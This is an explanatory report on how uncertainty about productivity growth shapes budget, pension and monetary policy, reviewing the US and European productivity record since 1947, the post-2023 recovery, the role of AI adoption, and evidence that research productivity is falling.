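# Planning economic policy for both technological stagnation and rapid innovation

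## Why does economic policy depend on the pace of technological progress?

Technological progress is the main reason an hour of work produces more today than it did a century ago. Governments can't know its future pace, but they have to assume one whenever they plan more than a year or two ahead, because tax revenue, the cost of pensions and the right level of interest rates all depend on how much the economy will be able to produce. Economists disagree widely about what to assume. Some think new technology adds less to output each year than it did in the middle of the twentieth century, and expect this to continue. This is called technological stagnation, a lasting slowdown in the rate of improvement rather than a halt in invention. Others expect a sharp acceleration from advanced AI, meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people are now paid to do.

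### Output per hour and what lies behind it

The simplest measure of progress is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the Social Security Trustees' yearly accounts of the American public pension system, defines it as real GDP (the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for price changes) divided by the total hours worked.

Small differences in the growth rate of output per hour compound into large differences in its level. If output per hour grows 1.1 percent a year, it is 39 percent higher after 30 years. At 2.5 percent a year, it is 110 percent higher. If two countries started level and grew at these rates, the faster one would end up producing about 50 percent more per hour. The two rates are close to those of the slowest and fastest of the six American business cycles between 1969 and 2019. The Cleveland Fed's *Unbalanced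 Growth and the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (1992) notes that growth of 2 percent a year doubles living standards in 35 years.

An economy can also grow because people work more hours. Total output growth is roughly the growth of hours plus the growth of output per hour. FRED Blog's *Slow…labor…productivity…growth* describes a period beginning in 2011 when the output of American businesses outside farming rose 2.7 percent a year, mostly because of extra hours. But growth in the American labour force has slowed, from about 2.6 percent a year in the 1969–1973 business cycle to 0.5 percent a year in the 2007–2019 cycle, and the Social Security Trustees expect 0.1 percent a year after 2035. On their central assumptions, nearly all of the country's later growth has to come from productivity, so a wrong productivity forecast would make the growth forecast wrong too.

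Labour productivity is an imperfect measure of technology because a firm can raise output per hour by buying more machines of a familiar kind for each worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) corrects for this by dividing output by a weighted combination of labour and capital, so the extra machines count as an input. The growth economist Robert Gordon, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, called TFP "the best available measure of innovation and technical change."

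Growth accounting puts the pieces together in one line:

**output growth = TFP growth + (capital's share × growth of capital) + (labour's share × growth of hours)**

The shares are the fractions of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. They serve as weights because, in a competitive market, each unit of an input earns roughly what an additional unit would add to output. Labour's share in the United States averaged about 0.62 between 1969 and 2019 on the Trustees' figures, so 0.6 for labour and 0.4 for capital are reasonable approximations. If capital grows 2.5 percent in a year, hours grow 0.5 percent and TFP grows 1 percent, output grows 1 + (0.4 × 2.5) + (0.6 × 0.5) = 2.3 percent. Subtracting the growth in hours gives labour productivity growth of 1.8 percent, of which 1 percentage point comes from TFP and 0.8 from more capital per hour worked.

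Statisticians calculate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) as the growth in output that changes in capital and hours worked don't explain. This remainder includes the effects of new technology, but also of other things. Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains how the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, handles some of them. Its models count better public infrastructure as higher productivity because the national accounts record almost no earnings from highways. The American immigration surge of the early 2020s lowers TFP for several years because the new workers were younger and less educated on average, while the scientists and engineers among them slowly raise it. Economists usually use TFP to measure technological progress because they lack a better measure, but a change of one or two tenths of a percentage point in its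 growth rate may have nothing to do with inventions.

### Where the estimate enters policy

Budget offices use TFP growth to estimate potential output, the most an economy can produce without pushing up inflation. CBO's estimate uses the same inputs as the formula above: the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock, and TFP in businesses outside farming. For the long run, Betz reports, CBO starts from a weighted average of TFP growth over the previous 25 years and adjusts for anything that departs markedly from that history. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential output will grow 2.1 percent a year to 2030 and 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. Incomes, profits and spending depend on that path, and tax revenue depends on them. Britain's budgets rest on a similar judgement. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026),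 the official forecast behind the October 2026 budget, has a section on potential output and productivity.

A forecast based on 25 years of history won't change much because of one good year, but it will also be slow to reflect a real break from the trend in either direction. CBO makes a small explicit allowance for AI, adding 0.1 percentage point a year to its projection of TFP growth over the coming decade (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner 2026, *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*).

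Central banks also need an estimate of potential output, to judge whether a busy economy is overheating or has become able to produce more. They also need an estimate of the natural rate of interest (r*), which is the inflation-adjusted rate that balances saving and investment when output is at its potential. A central bank stimulates the economy when it holds its own rate below r* and restrains it when it holds that rate above r*. Economists can't measure r* directly, so they infer it from models, and expected productivity is one of the things that affect it. Musalem (2026), in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of…*, explains that when people expect lasting growth, households want to borrow against their future incomes and firms want to invest, and both push interest rates up. Faster growth therefore raises both a government's revenue and the cost of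 servicing its debt.

Pension policy requires the longest forecasts of productivity growth. American law ties the benefits of new retirees to wages, which follow productivity, but raises the benefits of people already retired only in line with prices. When productivity growth speeds up, payroll tax receipts rise at once, while pension spending adjusts only as new cohorts retire, so the system costs less relative to GDP. The Social Security Trustees project its finances over 75 years, assuming in their central case that output per hour will grow 1.63 percent a year in the long run. Their pessimistic and optimistic cases assume 1.33 and 1.93 percent. Because growth compounds, output per hour would be 2.7 times its starting level after 75 years at the pessimistic rate and 4.2 times at the optimistic one.

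Even small changes in assumed productivity growth affect Social Security's projected finances. In 2026 the Trustees raised their assumed average productivity growth for the decade to 2035 by 0.05 percentage points. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, reports that this improved the 75-year balance by 0.10 percent of taxable payroll, against a total shortfall of 4.42 percent. She finds the change unpersuasive. The Trustees' own background paper did not take a position on whether productivity growth was picking up, and CBO assumes growth of only 1.3 percent a year over nearly the same decade. Her objection is fair, since a government can make a pension system look healthier this way without changing taxes or benefits. However, a revision of this size removes only about 2 percent of the shortfall.

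Economic growth helps less with health care costs because those costs rise with income. Richer societies buy more medicine and pay nurses and doctors more. Dynan and colleagues explain that CBO expects Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, to spend more per patient in the long run as GDP per person rises, and adds a further allowance for rising medical costs.

### Two kinds of stagnation

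Technological stagnation is different from secular stagnation, which is a lasting shortage of demand. ("Secular" here means long-term.) In secular stagnation, people want to save more than firms want to invest, even at very low interest rates, and the economy keeps producing less than it could. The American economist Alvin Hansen named the idea at the end of the Great Depression. He feared slumps that would leave "a hard and seemingly immovable core of unemployment," as he put it in a speech published in 1939 and quoted in Conversable Economist's *Secular Stagnation Back to Alvin Hansen* (2013).

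Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the idea at an International Monetary Fund conference in November 2013. He was puzzled that the enormous credit boom before the 2008 crisis had not overheated the economy, and that the end of the crisis had not brought a proper recovery. Both would make sense if r* had fallen below zero, a level to which central banks could hardly cut interest rates. In *Demand Side Secular Stagnation* (2015), Summers traced the argument back to Hansen's worry that investment demand would be too weak to absorb everything people wished to save.

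The right policy for slow growth depends on whether the cause is weak demand or slow technological progress. If demand is weak, workers and machines stand idle, and a government can put them to use by borrowing and spending, while low interest rates keep the borrowing cheap. If technology is improving slowly, there may be no idle capacity. Extra spending then mostly raises prices, and faster growth has to come from research, skills, investment and the spread of better methods, all of which take years. The payoff from public works also depends on which condition a country faces. Betz reports CBO's estimate that an extra $500 billion of federal infrastructure spending would raise GDP in 2034 by 0.12 percent if the government paid for it by cutting other spending, but by only 0.05 percent if it borrowed the money. The standard explanation for such a gap is that, in an economy already near capacity,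 government borrowing takes savings that private firms would have invested. When demand is weak, those savings would otherwise have gone unused.

Weak demand and slow technological progress can occur together. Capital Economics' *Picking apart the threat from secular stagnation* points out that Hansen's pessimism was partly about supply, since he doubted that the American economy could keep expanding its capacity as it had. Slow progress can also cause weak demand and lower r*, because it leaves firms with fewer projects worth financing. Growth is low in both cases, so telling them apart requires other indicators. Weak demand brings unemployment, low inflation and very low interest rates, whereas slow technological progress leads to weak TFP growth even when everyone who wants a job has one.

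The United States in 2026 does not look short of demand. Musalem, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described inflation in May as well above target and the labour market as stable. By October, Ma (2026), in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone…*, reported long-term government bond yields at their highest in 24 years. But high yields are poor evidence about technology. Ma attributes them to a strong economy, expected rate rises, high oil prices, and heavy borrowing by the government and the companies building AI data centres.

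### Two ways to plan wrongly

A government can plan for a boom that does not come. The Federal Reserve made a similar mistake in the 1970s when, in Musalem's account, its policymakers overestimated productivity growth and the economy's potential. They thought an overstretched economy still had room to grow, inflation took hold, and ending it required a severe recession. Governments make the same mistake in their budgets when they rely on growth that does not come to pay for tax cuts or spending commitments. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of the national debt in September 2026 that "with 3% growth, we grow our way out of this". A few weeks later Phillip Swagel, the director of CBO, replied in effect that growth alone would probably not be enough.

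In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Philip Luck uses Congressional Budget Office sensitivity estimates to project how weaker productivity growth would affect the federal budget. He estimates that each tenth of a percentage point by which growth falls short of expectations adds about $300 billion to deficits over ten years. He suspects that much of the recent American pickup came from firms shedding workers they had kept on through the pandemic, a gain that cannot be repeated. If that part of the pickup reversed completely, he estimates that the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more.

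The larger figure corresponds to a forecasting error of around 0.7 percentage point a year, but CBO's allowance for AI is only 0.1 point. By the same rule of thumb, disappointment about AI alone would cost nearer $300 billion, which is modest next to the $24.4 trillion of deficits that CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* projects for 2027 to 2036. The growth that politicians may add to the official forecast is a greater danger than the forecast itself, and so are errors that persist for decades and compound.

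The opposite mistake is to plan for slow growth when a boom is on its way. Hansen's warning is the standard example. The Independent recounts that within a decade the United States had entered one of the greatest booms in history, driven by new technology and a surge in births. A government that acts on such a forecast may cut pensions or raise taxes more than it needs to, or reject investments that a larger economy would have repaid. A central bank may restrain growth that is not inflationary. The Federal Reserve avoided that in the 1990s by recognising that information technology had raised productivity. It did not raise its interest rate even though the economy seemed to be growing faster than its potential, although Musalem stresses that it did not cut the rate in response to higher productivity either.

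Unexpected growth can also hurt people in ways that barely show up in a budget forecast. In the most extreme of Dynan and colleagues' four AI scenarios, total factor productivity grows a full percentage point a year faster than the Congressional Budget Office projects. Yet unemployment rises by 2 percentage points, the share of adults in the labour force falls by 4 points, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the top fifth of the distribution. A finance ministry that had prepared only for stagnation would have less debt than it expected but no plan for the people out of work.

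## Has productivity growth slowed, and has it recovered since 2023?

American productivity growth slowed sharply in the early 1970s, recovered in the mid-1990s and slowed again around 2005. Since 2023 it has been faster, at or a little above its average since the Second World War. It is too early to tell whether this will last. AI probably did not start the recovery, because very few firms were using it at the time.

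### The record in the United States and Europe

Fast growth is fairly recent. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, cite estimates that American GDP per person grew 0.7 percent a year from 1700 to 1820, 1.3 percent from 1820 to 1870 and 2.0 percent over the following century. Growth in output per hour also rose around 1870 and stayed high for roughly 100 years. Since then it has alternated between slow and fast periods.

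| Period | Growth in US output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.5 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8 |
| 2005–2015 | 1.3 |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5 |
| Late 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |

The first four rates come from Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown* (2017). The last two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' official quarterly release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026). These two cover whole business cycles, so they overlap with the others. All six rates are for businesses outside farming.

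Baily and colleagues attribute most of the slow growth since 1970 to weak TFP growth. Robert Gordon, in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), estimated that TFP grew 1.89 percent a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.57 percent between 1970 and 1994. Annual growth recovered to 1.03 percent in the decade to 2004, then fell to 0.40 percent over the next decade. The recovery came mainly from information technology. Computers and chips were rapidly getting better and cheaper, the United States made a lot of them, and firms in industries such as retail reorganised their work around them.

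Western Europe slowed too, but from a much higher rate. In the fifteen countries that belonged to the European Union before 2004, output per hour grew 5.3 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, 2.4 percent from 1973 to 1995 and 1.5 percent from 1995 to 2006, according to a 2008 paper by Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer on Europe's productivity gap with the United States. Some of this slowdown was inevitable, because the gains from postwar rebuilding and copying American methods were temporary. But that doesn't explain why European growth fell after 1995 just as American growth was rising, so Europe largely missed the gains from information technology.

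Productivity has grown more slowly in the euro area than in the United States since 2019. Euro area output per hour grew about 1 percent a year between 1995 and 2019. The European Central Bank calculated in 2024 that it had risen only 0.9 percent in total between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2024, while American output per hour rose 6.7 percent.

In Britain, output per hour grew around 2 percent a year in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis and roughly half a percent a year in the decade after it. The recent record depends on how statisticians count hours. In November 2026 the Office for National Statistics stopped relying on its household survey, which had been recording too many hours, and adopted a method that combines several sources. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 8.8 percent above its 2019 level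 on the new method and 3.4 percent above it on the old one. Over seven years, that is growth of about 1.2 percent a year on the new method and 0.5 percent on the old. The two methods use the same output figures and give similar results for the years before the pandemic, so the slowdown after 2008 appears on both.

### Why the slowdown might be permanent

Gordon thinks growth was fast between 1870 and 1970 because of a cluster of inventions that no later period can repeat: electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and sewers, modern chemicals and medicines, and the telephone, radio and film. These changed almost everything about daily life, and many of the changes could happen only once. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet aircraft, and has not become faster since the late 1950s. Homes that were freezing in winter and stifling in summer came to have an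 even temperature all year. Piped water and appliances freed women from hauling water and scrubbing laundry, so millions could take paid jobs.

Gordon sees computing as a narrower revolution. It transformed entertainment, communication and the handling of information, which make up a small part of what people spend, but did much less for food, clothing, housing or transport. Offices had switched to networked computers by about 2005, and he thinks most of the productivity gain was over by then. In a 2012 paper, he asked readers to choose between having running water and indoor toilets but only the electronics of 2002, and having every later gadget but no plumbing. He expected everyone to choose the plumbing.

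Gordon's book also describes "headwinds" that would slow the growth of ordinary incomes regardless of technology: rising inequality, schooling that has stopped improving, an ageing population and government debt. He forecast that from 2015 to 2040 output per hour would grow 1.2 percent a year, but the median person's after-tax income would grow only 0.3 percent a year.

Gordon's historical argument is strong, but his forecast is weaker. Indoor plumbing can only arrive once, but the same is true of any invention. The forecast depends on whether new inventions of similar importance will follow, and Gordon's evidence that they won't is mostly that they didn't between 1970 and 2014. Baily and colleagues cite research by Fort and others that found no long-run fall in high-quality patenting, which is some evidence against a general decline in invention. They think the American economy has also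 become worse at spreading good ideas, with leading firms still improving while the rest fall behind. That would slow growth even if invention continued at its old pace, and policy could do more about it than about a decline in invention. Gordon considered AI in 2016 and expected its effects to be gradual, but he was writing before generative AI existed.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, had made a related case in *The Great Stagnation* (2011), arguing that the United States grew quickly by picking "low-hanging fruit" and that most of it was gone. By this he meant free land, the great inventions that Gordon describes, and the many bright children who had never been to secondary school. About 6 percent of young Americans finished high school in 1900 and about 80 percent did by the late 1960s, so another increase of that size was impossible.

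Cowen's main statistic was median family income in the United States, which more than doubled after inflation between 1947 and 1973, then rose only 22 percent between 1973 and 2004. Median income is an imperfect measure of technological progress because it also depends on how income is distributed, and American inequality rose after the 1970s. Cowen also thought the official growth figures were too high. Statisticians value much of government, health care and education at what they cost, so wasteful spending in these areas counts as output.

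Unlike Gordon, Cowen expected the stagnation to end, though he did not know when. He was more concerned about how people behave in the meantime. He thought the 2008 financial crisis happened partly because households, banks and governments had borrowed as if the economy were still growing at its old rate.

### Do the statistics leave out free digital goods?

A common reply to both authors is that growth never really slowed and that statisticians have failed to measure it. A phone now replaces a camera, a map, a music player and an encyclopedia, and many of its services are free. GDP counts goods and services at market prices, so a free service adds very little to GDP, however much people value it.

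David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested whether mismeasurement explains the slowdown in a 2016 paper for the Brookings Institution. They agreed that official figures understate the improvement in computers and software. But mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if it had become worse when growth slowed, and they found that it had not. Statisticians were already underestimating the improvement in computer hardware between 1995 and 2004, when the United States made more of it. Correcting the figures therefore adds more to growth before 2004 than after it, which makes the slowdown in labour productivity slightly larger. They also thought that people get most of the benefit of free services such as search and social media in their leisure time. That benefit is real, but it doesn't mean that businesses are producing more per hour.

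In a 2017 paper, Syverson found that productivity had slowed in dozens of rich countries, and that the slowdowns were no larger in countries where people used or produced more digital technology. If uncounted digital goods were the cause, the slowdowns should have been larger in those countries. He also calculated that American output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate. Even the largest estimates of the internet's value to its users, beyond what they pay for it, came to only about a third of that sum.

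For his third test, Syverson calculated that the digital industries would have had to grow several times as much as the official figures show to supply the missing output. He found this implausible. His last test concerned the gap between total income and total spending, which should be equal. Measured income had exceeded measured spending, and some economists took this as a sign that firms were paying workers to make products that the firms then gave away. Syverson found that the gap had opened before productivity slowed and came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

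Later research has put the value of free services higher without changing this conclusion. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, and several colleagues paid people to give up Facebook for a month to find out what it was worth to them. They estimated that counting this value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage point a year to American growth. That is a lot for one website, but the slowdown after 2004 was about 1.5 points. The dispute matters even less for budgets, because a government can't tax the pleasure people get from a free service. Its tax revenue depends on the slower growth that statisticians measure.

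### The recovery since 2023

The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) puts American labour productivity growth at about 2.5 percent a year from 2023 to the middle of 2026, compared with 1.1 percent from 2011 to 2019. The choice of periods exaggerates the improvement. The years from 2011 to 2019 were the weakest part of a business cycle that averaged 1.5 percent, and the later period begins just after a fall. Annual productivity growth rose to nearly 7 percent during the pandemic, partly because so many low-wage workers lost their jobs, and by early 2022 it was about minus 2 percent. Measuring from late 2019 avoids most of this distortion and gives the 2.1 percent in the table, which is 0.6 point higher than in the previous cycle. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2.1 percent is also the average since 1947.

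Growth has also been uneven. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* series, which reports quarterly growth at an annual rate, shows 4.2 percent in the second quarter of 2025 and 5.2 percent in the third, then 1.6 percent in the fourth and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Growth then picked up to 2.1 percent in the second quarter and 4.9 percent in the third, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). Output per hour rose 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter.

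Estimates of productivity growth change a good deal after publication. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first third-quarter estimate in early November. A month later, the estimate rose from 3.6 to 4.9 percent, after government statisticians had raised their estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The second-quarter estimate was 1.4 percent in September. The first-quarter estimate was initially 0.8 percent. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the bureau had cut it to 0.3 percent, but by September it was back at 0.8.

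Revisions to hours worked can change estimates of productivity growth over several years. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) lowered its estimates of hours for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. Together with the new figure for the end of 2025, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. Weaker quarters then brought the average down again.

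Productivity has so far grown faster than Gordon forecast. He has a bet with Brynjolfsson, who wins if productivity growth in US nonfarm businesses averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. After the strong third quarter, Brynjolfsson would win if growth averaged roughly 1 percent a year for the rest of the decade.

### Why a new trend takes years to confirm

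Musalem reported in May 2026 that St. Louis Fed staff estimated a 25 percent chance, as of the first quarter, that the United States was in a period of high productivity growth. They used a regime-switching model, a method that James Kahn and Robert Rich developed in a 2007 paper. The model assumes that the underlying growth rate is always in one of two regimes, fast or slow, and that each usually lasts for many years. Nobody can observe the current regime directly, so the model estimates the probability of each from published figures and updates it every quarter.

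The updating follows Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

**new odds of fast growth = old odds × (probability of this quarter's figure if growth is fast ÷ probability of it if growth is slow)**

A simplified example shows how slowly quarterly data change the probability that fast growth has returned. Suppose growth averages 2.8 percent a year in the fast regime, as in 1995–2004, and 1.5 percent in the slow one, as in 1974–1994, and that quarterly figures scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A 25 percent chance of fast growth means odds of one to three. The second quarter's 2.1 percent hardly changes those odds because it lies almost halfway between the two averages. The third quarter's 4.9 percent is about 1.8 times as likely under fast growth as under slow growth, which raises the chance of fast growth to about 37 percent, so slow growth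 is still more likely. If the economy had entered the fast regime, it would take about six years of typical quarters to raise the probability from 25 to 90 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 points, closer to the scatter of the past few years, it would take about four.

Kahn and Rich's full model detects a change of regime faster than this because it also uses consumer spending and workers' pay. Over long periods, both should grow at about the same rate as productivity, and people tend to spend more when they expect their incomes to keep rising. Kahn and Rich found that productivity figures alone were not enough to identify a change of regime. They calculated that the additional data would have let their method detect the mid-1990s acceleration within two years.

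Pay data are currently evidence against a new period of fast productivity growth. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay after inflation was 0.1 percent lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Workers' share of business output had fallen to 52.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But relying on pay may be a weakness in the method. If new technology is replacing workers and shifting income to the owners of capital, productivity could speed up for years without pay following, and a model that assumes the two move together would be slow to detect the change.

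Using a different method, Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, reached a more hopeful estimate. He put the American productivity trend at 2.5 percent in the first quarter, the strongest since the boom of 1997 to 2005. He used a Hodrick–Prescott filter, which draws a smooth curve through the data and treats it as the trend. This works well in the middle of a series, where there are data on both sides, but at the end a few good years can bend the curve upwards because there are no later figures to correct it. His estimate conflicts less with the St. Louis Fed's than it appears to, because his is of how fast productivity has been growing lately and the Fed's is of how likely that pace is to last.

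### The productivity J-curve

AI might also be making productivity look worse than it is. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson, explains how. Firms rarely benefit from a general-purpose technology, one useful across most of the economy, as soon as they buy it. They first have to redesign jobs, train staff and reorganise their data. This work creates something valuable, but firms do not sell it, so statisticians mostly leave it out of output while still counting the hours spent on it.

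Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and the firm takes 10 of them off production to build a new AI-based process. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10 percent. Two years later all 100 workers are back in production, and with the new process they make 108 units. Measured productivity has risen 20 percent from its low point, which overstates the improvement because much of the gain is a return on work that never appeared in the accounts. Over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

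The authors estimated that counting the hidden investment associated with computer hardware and software would have made the level of American TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official figure by the end of 2017. But they infer the value of the hidden assets from stock prices, by measuring how much a firm's computers add to its market value beyond what the computers cost. In a stock market boom, this method could count investors' optimism as real assets.

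The J-curve is a good reason not to treat weak productivity figures as proof that AI is useless. It is much less helpful for explaining a recovery, because if AI adoption was still at an early stage in 2023, the theory predicts that it would have held measured productivity down. The theory is hard to prove wrong over short periods, since it is consistent with slow growth now and fast growth later. Musalem mentions another reason why successes at individual firms may not show up in national figures. When one industry becomes more productive and its prices fall, people often spend the savings on other things, including services such as care and teaching, where productivity grows slowly. More of the workforce then ends up in those services.

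### What else could have caused the recovery

Generative AI is unlikely to have started the recovery, because productivity growth settled at its higher level around the middle of 2023, well under a year after ChatGPT's release. Few firms were using AI at the time. According to US Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fleming, fewer than 4 percent of American firms used it to produce goods or services in October 2023, rising to 10 percent in October 2025. By April 2026 about 20 percent used it for some business purpose, though part of that increase came from a broader survey question. Large companies use AI more than small ones, but in 2025 fewer than 6 percent of the biggest listed firms outside the technology sector had built it deeply into their work, compared with half of those in the technology sector.

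AI may have contributed to productivity growth more recently, especially among technology firms. Soft Machines' *The economic impact of AI* attributes part of the American upturn to rising oil and gas production and part to the technology sector itself. It also notes strong growth in services that use technology rather than develop it. AI could plausibly have helped there. Musalem cites research by St. Louis Fed economists showing that productivity rose in occupations where AI use became more common.

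Musalem himself gives more weight to other kinds of automation. Wages and other costs rose quickly after the pandemic, and firms responded by spending heavily on labour-saving equipment and software, most of it unrelated to generative AI. If this is right, the gains have mostly come outside factories. The Bureau of Labor Statistics finds that manufacturing productivity has grown 0.5 percent a year since late 2019, compared with a long-run average of 2.1 percent. Its first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was a growth rate of 0.3 percent.

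Some of the increase in output per hour reflects more capital per worker, but not all of it, because Musalem reports that TFP growth has also recovered to near its postwar average. He still expects a recovery based on automation and extra capital to fade, since each additional machine of the same kind tends to add less to output than the last.

Reallocation after the pandemic may also explain the faster growth. Many Americans changed jobs in 2021 and 2022, often for better-paid work, and new businesses opened in unusually large numbers. Firms may also have been shedding surplus staff, as Luck suspects. If one-off changes like these added 3 percent to output per hour over three years, growth would be 1 percentage point a year higher during those years and then return to its earlier rate, but output per hour would remain 3 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

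Errors in counting hours could account for some of the rest. Fleming points out that employers' monthly reports of staff numbers include unauthorised immigrants, but the unemployment insurance records that statisticians use to correct those reports leave many of them out. If these people are still at work, official hours are too low and measured productivity is too high. Nobody knows how large the error is, but missing 1 percent of all hours by the end of a three-year period would add about 0.3 percentage points a year to measured productivity growth, half of the improvement on the previous business cycle.

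The euro area offers a rough check on these explanations. Its firms could buy the same AI systems and most of the same machinery as American firms, yet their productivity barely rose between 2019 and 2024. The American recovery, at least in its first years, therefore probably came from things Europe had less of, such as a large technology industry, cheap domestic energy and workers who change jobs easily. British output per hour did rise 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, though more than half of that gain came in a single quarter. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles note a suggestion in the Financial Times that AI may partly explain the country's strong recent growth.

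## Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Each researcher adds much less to productivity growth today than in the mid-twentieth century. Rich countries have kept growing because they employ many times more researchers. The standard model of this process predicts that if the number of researchers stopped rising, growth would slow a great deal, but gradually, over decades. Economists are less sure why research has become less productive, and some doubt that steady percentage growth was ever the right thing to expect.

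### Research productivity

Gordon and Cowen argued from history that the easiest inventions are behind us. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tried to measure the change. They start from a simple ratio:

**research productivity = growth rate of TFP ÷ effective number of researchers**

The study calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research and development spending by the pay of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire. Less able researchers earn less, so they count for less. For a single field, the study replaces TFP with a more specific measure, such as crop yield. It defines an "idea" as a percentage improvement, so a constant flow of ideas produces a constant growth rate.

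Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, which would mean that a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever. Bloom and colleagues found instead that research productivity is falling in almost every area they examined.

| Field | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of | Years for research productivity to halve |
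|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 | 10 |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 | 7 |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6 | 12 | 11 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24 | 25 | 10 |

Computer chips are the clearest case. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows 35 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If research productivity had stayed the same, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014. The estimated rise in research effort depends on which spending counts as chip research, but the industry-wide estimates all lie between 8-fold and 26-fold.

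In the whole economy, most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the rise in research effort. Slower TFP growth accounts for less than a factor of two. Using either of two alternative pay measures in Bloom and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2019) reduces the estimated annual decline from about 5 percent to a little over 4 percent.

The medical evidence is less clear. The years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published cancer trial rose in the decade before 1985, then fell from more than eight in 1985 to just over one in 2006. If all cancer publications are counted instead of only trials, the fall between 1975 and 2006 is only 1.2-fold. But publications are a doubtful measure of research effort, because scientists have career reasons to publish more papers whether or not they do more research. New drugs are a better test, and research productivity for them had fallen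 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a 5-fold fall by 2014. The study's one exception is cotton, where research productivity rose if research on pests and weeds is counted alongside seed research.

Research productivity has fallen across the economy as a whole, at least in the United States since the 1930s, and not only within individual fields. New fields could have kept overall productivity steady by opening as older ones were exhausted, as electricity followed steam, but they have not offset the decline.

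The statistics may also undercount early research. An engineer improving a machine on the factory floor in 1935 probably did not appear in any research budget, so the 23-fold rise in research effort could be an overestimate. But undercounting could explain the whole decline in research productivity only if the records omitted more than nine-tenths of the research done in the 1930s and included nearly all of today's.

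### Why growth depends on a growing number of researchers

If research productivity keeps falling, an economy needs ever more researchers to grow at the same rate. The semi-endogenous growth model formalizes this relationship. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) explains that the model starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas each worker needs their own computer. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, which depends on how many people look for them.

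Let A be the stock of ideas, which TFP measures, and S the number of researchers. The model assumes that

**new ideas per year = c × S^λ × A^φ**

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas; at a lower value they find fewer than that, because some of them do the same work. The exponent φ (phi) describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that existing knowledge helps researchers, and a negative φ means that the easy discoveries have gone. The model requires φ to be below 1.

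The long-run growth rate follows in three steps.

1. Divide both sides by A to turn new ideas into a growth rate: g = c × S^λ ÷ A^(1−φ).
2. For g to stay constant, the top and bottom of that fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λ × n. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) × g.
3. Set the two equal and solve for g:

**long-run growth = λ × n ÷ (1 − φ)**

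The economy moves towards this rate by itself. When TFP grows faster than this, the denominator of the fraction grows faster than the numerator, so TFP growth slows. When TFP grows more slowly, its growth speeds up.

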